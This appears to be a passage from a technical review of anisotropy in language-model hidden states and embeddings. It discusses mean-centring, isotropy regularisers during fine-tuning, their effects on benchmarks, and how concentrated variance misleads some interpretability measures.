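Models trained on more text also had a higher effective rank, but this result is hard to interpret. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of training steps constant, so training on more text meant using larger batches, which raise the rank on their own.

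The effective rank did not reliably indicate model quality. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. In the smallest models, weak weight decay gave the best loss but also a very low effective rank. An association between geometry and performance across published models may therefore come from settings that influence both.

The final hidden states varied much less than the output matrices. Weak weight decay even had opposite effects on the two, making the output embeddings less isotropic by the partition-function score but the hidden states less alike. The relation between log-probabilities and $\bar h$ suggests that this happens because weak decay permits longer output embeddings, which let the hidden states encode word frequencies with a smaller common component.

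Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing models trained with matched settings. Most of the evidence on which architectures are anisotropic doesn't meet this standard, because families such as OPT, BLOOM and Qwen3 differ in batch size, data and optimizer settings as well as in design. The Pythia suite comes closer, because its models share the same data and batch size, but their learning rates vary with model size. Retraining Pythia-160M with different learning rates and weight decays, and with its two sublayers in sequence, would show whether the late collapse occurs in small models generally or results from how EleutherAI trained these models.

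## What happens to a model when its anisotropy is reduced?

Removing the component that hidden states have in common should worsen a model's predictions if the model needs it to attend sharply, but should do no harm if it is a by-product of training. In practice, removing it from vectors a trained model has already produced often improves comparisons between words or texts, while penalising it during fine-tuning tends to lower scores slightly. Neither result establishes the cause of anisotropy, because no experiment so far has trained a model from the start with this component removed from the hidden states that feed attention.

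### Subtracting the mean and the top components

The best-known remedy works on finished vectors. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, developed it for word2vec and GloVe, whose vectors don't depend on context:

1. Subtract the mean of all the word vectors.
2. Find the principal components of the centred vectors, which are the directions in which they vary most.
3. Remove each vector's part along the top few components, about one for every hundred dimensions.

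In five sets of English vectors, the length of the mean vector was between a quarter and just over half of the vectors' average length. The top components partly encoded how often a word occurs. The procedure raised the rank correlation with human judgements by 1.7 points on average over seven word-similarity datasets, although with GloVe it lowered the correlation on one dataset by 2.6 points. Sentence similarity improved by 4% on average over 21 datasets. Word analogies improved by only 0.4%, probably because solving an analogy already subtracts one vector from another, which cancels part of what they share.

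Subtracting the mean doesn't always change which pairs look most alike. Suppose again that each vector is a common part of length $m$ plus an individual part at right angles to it, but let the individual parts have different lengths $s_i$. If the cosine between two individual parts is $\rho$, then

$$\cos(x_i,x_j)=\frac{m^2+s_is_j\,\rho}{\sqrt{(m^2+s_i^2)(m^2+s_j^2)}} .$$

When all the individual parts are equally long, a higher $\rho$ always gives a higher cosine, so centring changes the cosines but not their ranking. When the lengths differ, the ranking before centring can be wrong. With $m=3$, an unrelated pair ($\rho=0$) with individual parts of length 0.5 has a cosine of 0.97, while a related pair ($\rho=0.8$) with parts of length 2 has a cosine of 0.94. After centring, the cosines are 0 and 0.8.

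Rudman and Eickhoff argue that such gains probably have nothing to do with isotropy, which they define by the covariance alone. Whatever we call the property, the gains don't tell us whether a model needs its common component. The model has already made its predictions by the time we edit the vectors. Even a linear classifier trained on the edited vectors could have made the same predictions from the originals, because its bias can absorb the mean:

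$$w\cdot(x-\mu)+b=w\cdot x+(b-w\cdot\mu).$$

### Penalties on the output embeddings

*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of enforcing isotropy during fine-tuning. The first uses a cosine penalty to push output embeddings apart. The second, spectrum control, pulls the singular values of the output matrix towards a preset, slowly falling curve. The third trains an invertible function that maps the hidden states to a cloud of points spread evenly in all directions.

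On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, they made 100 comparisons with unmodified models and found two significant improvements. Chance alone would produce two or three. For translation with multilingual BART, they report:

| Method | Isotropy score, English–Romanian | BLEU, English–Romanian | BLEU, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 26.15 | 22.81 |
| Cosine penalty | 0.88 | 26.07 | 23.03 |
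| Spectrum control (polynomial) | 1.00 | 22.94 | 16.27 |

BLEU measures overlap with human translations, so higher is better. The cosine penalty changed neither isotropy nor quality, so it doesn't show how reducing anisotropy affects translation. Spectrum control made the embeddings nearly isotropic, as measured here, but made the translations much worse. Ding and colleagues advise against calibration.

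The loss in quality may not come from isotropy, though. Spectrum control sets the absolute size of each singular value, so it can change the overall scale of the output matrix as well as the relative sizes of its singular values. The isotropy score, a ratio of partition-function values, also rises when vectors get shorter. Isotropic output embeddings don't seem harmful in themselves, because Coupled Adam and output centring, which work from the start of training, remove most of the common component without a comparable loss.

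Very uneven output matrices can cause problems when a model's weights are rounded to fewer bits, a common way to save memory. When Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the weights of their small models, those whose output matrices had a low effective rank usually lost the most accuracy. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, predicted well before rounding and badly afterwards. Low effective rank made little difference to how well the models learned from fine-tuning or how much they forgot.

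### Raising and lowering isotropy during fine-tuning

Rudman and Eickhoff worked on hidden states directly. Their method, I-STAR, adds a term to the loss of the fine-tuning task:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{IsoScore}^\star).$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the hidden states more isotropic and a negative $\lambda$ makes them less isotropic. They fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase, grammaticality and question answering, with five random seeds each. They tried values of $\lambda$ from −5 to 5, and the best value was negative for every model and task.

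For comparison, they trained models with CosReg, which penalises the average cosine similarity between the last layer's hidden states. We used their scores to calculate the average changes relative to ordinary fine-tuning shown below.

| Model | I-STAR, negative $\lambda$ | Tasks improved | CosReg | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | +0.50 | 6 of 9 | −1.33 | 2 of 9 |
| BERT | +0.31 | 8 of 9 | −0.44 | 3 of 9 |
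| DistilBERT | +0.25 | 7 of 9 | −0.31 | 2 of 9 |

The consistent sign of $\lambda$ is good evidence that making these models less isotropic works better than making them more isotropic. Whether it also works better than not adjusting isotropy at all is less clear. The average gain is about 0.35 points, and part of it could come from selection, because Rudman and Eickhoff chose each I-STAR model from 24 combinations of two extra settings.

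I-STAR is also an imperfect test of the common component. IsoScore\* ignores the mean of its input vectors, but Rudman and Eickhoff pool the hidden states of all layers before computing the score. The covariance of the pooled set is the average covariance within layers plus the covariance of the layers' means. A common component that changes from layer to layer therefore counts as variance, and the penalty can change it without affecting the spread within any layer. I-STAR mainly changed the early layers, and the later ones stayed highly anisotropic even with a positive $\lambda$.

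CosReg targets the common component, and it moved the mean of the last layer's hidden states close to zero. But no attention sublayer takes those hidden states as input. BERT can also satisfy the penalty by adjusting the shift $\beta$ of its last normalisation, without changing the earlier layers. The small losses in BERT and DistilBERT are therefore weak evidence about whether attention needs a common component.

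ALBERT may be more informative because it uses the same weights in every layer, so adjusting the last normalisation changes all the others too. Its scores fell the most under CosReg, including by about five points each on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and CoLA, which tests grammaticality. Moving the common component in the earlier layers may have caused the loss. However, any change to shared weights affects every layer, so the loss could also come from disturbing the early layers in some unrelated way.

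### Do separate classes require anisotropy?

One proposed reason why less isotropy helps is that classification needs clusters. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that a set of vectors can't both form well-separated clusters and be isotropic. They argue that isotropy requires all vectors to be far apart, whereas good clusters require vectors of the same class to be close together.

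This claim is too strong in general. Three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle are perfectly separated, yet within their plane the variance is the same in every direction. The proof uses the total variance in place of how evenly the variance is spread across directions, but the total measures how large the cloud of points is, not how round.

There is still a real conflict when a task has few classes. If each of $k$ classes shrinks to a point, the points span at most $k-1$ dimensions. In a $D$-dimensional space with $D\ge k-1$, the formula for IsoScore then gives

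$$\mathrm{IsoScore}\le\frac{k-2}{D-1}.$$

With two classes the score is zero, and with three classes in 768 dimensions it is at most 0.0013. Most of Rudman and Eickhoff's tasks have two classes, so a preference for low isotropy is unsurprising on those tasks. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which is more than the number of dimensions in its hidden states, so the bound doesn't force its final hidden states to be anisotropic.

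Mickus and colleagues also trained word and sentence vectors directly on four classification tasks. As the clusters became sharper, IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, so the direction of the change is more informative than the size of the correlations. Ait-Saada and Nadif studied text clustering in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (2023) and, according to Mickus and colleagues, found that highly anisotropic representations gave good clusters.

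Search and similarity tasks instead need a graded ranking, and clusters can cause sudden jumps in that ranking. This may be why isotropy tends to help with these tasks. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reviews earlier work on this and concludes that the best level of isotropy may depend on the task. *REZE* (2026) describes a regulariser for text-embedding models that, compared with standard training, more than tripled IsoScore on finance and code benchmarks and more than doubled it on chemistry. But the regulariser also limits how far training moves the representations, so we can't attribute its effects to isotropy alone.

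The common component does not affect clustering, because adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves the distances between them unchanged. Clusters can therefore occur at any average cosine similarity.

### Isotropy and forecasting

Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue for isotropy in *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*. They ran five Transformer-based forecasting models on 12 real and 10 synthetic datasets and found that higher isotropy went with lower error. In a small model they trained, a dataset of linear trends had an average cosine of 0.0000023 and an error of 0.0000096, compared with 0.12 and 0.038 for a dataset of random noise.

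The difficulty of the data is a confounder, because no model can forecast random noise well, whatever the geometry of its hidden states. Shelim and colleagues didn't change the isotropy of any model while keeping the data fixed, so we can't conclude from their results that isotropy improves forecasts.

They also measured cosines within clusters after subtracting each cluster's mean. This removes the common component, and the average cosine between centred vectors tends to be close to zero however the vectors are spread. Before centring, the models were far from isotropic. In every layer of Chronos-Bolt, which has 512 dimensions, a single direction accounted for at least 80% of the variance, yet the model forecast well.

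Their theoretical argument is that a model can shift all its logits by a constant without changing its training loss, which could distort the results of a task that uses the raw logits. They propose isotropy as a safeguard. But their small model computes its forecast from the softmax probabilities, which such a shift doesn't change.

### Interpretability methods that fail

Anisotropy can mislead researchers even when it doesn't harm the model. Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of how much languages share representations inside a multilingual model. One of them, GMM dominance, keeps only the directions that cover 98% of the variance and fits a statistical cluster to each language. It then counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own language's.

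This method gave Qwen3-8B a high score for sharing, 0.90, because the method had discarded the information about language. In the layers with high scores, a classifier restricted to the retained directions could identify a token's language no better than chance, but from the discarded directions it was right 96% to 99% of the time.

The method also gave the multilingual XGLM-4.5B and the mostly English OPT-6.7B the same score, 0.03. But when Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned both models on English and tested them in other languages, XGLM did much better, scoring 0.55 to OPT's 0.41.

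These failures come from how the variance is distributed, not from a high average cosine similarity. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but only Qwen3-8B's variance is concentrated in two directions.

Interlingual local overlap, a measure that uses the whole hidden state, was much more reliable. It counts how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages, and its correlation with performance across languages was 0.90. Subtracting the mean changed its values by only 0.003 on average. We would expect this if the individual parts of the hidden states have similar lengths, because subtracting the mean then barely changes the order of the neighbours.

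Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic models and performed best across languages. Holmström and colleagues conclude that anisotropy harms some measurements of sharing between languages, not the transfer of skills between them. The comparison shows that a model can perform well with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, but it can't show that anisotropy helps, because Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion.

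### Which experiments bear on the cause?

A model may perform worse without its common component even if it could have learned to work without one. Llama-2-7B, for example, fails without its massive activations, but models with explicit attention biases do not develop them. Fine-tuning experiments cannot rule out this possibility either, because they start from weights that formed around anisotropic hidden states and leave only a few epochs for those weights to change. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge this limitation and suggest using I-STAR in pretraining.

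*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses regularisation to raise or lower isotropy while models continue pretraining on African languages. Its pilot models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, had already finished their original pretraining, so the design tests how models adapt to a change in isotropy rather than why anisotropy arose.

Interventions that begin with the first training step avoid this problem, but Coupled Adam acts on token embeddings and gated attention acts on attention sinks, so neither directly controls the average cosine between hidden states. A more direct test would be to keep the common component out of the inputs to attention throughout pretraining and check whether attention still becomes sharp.
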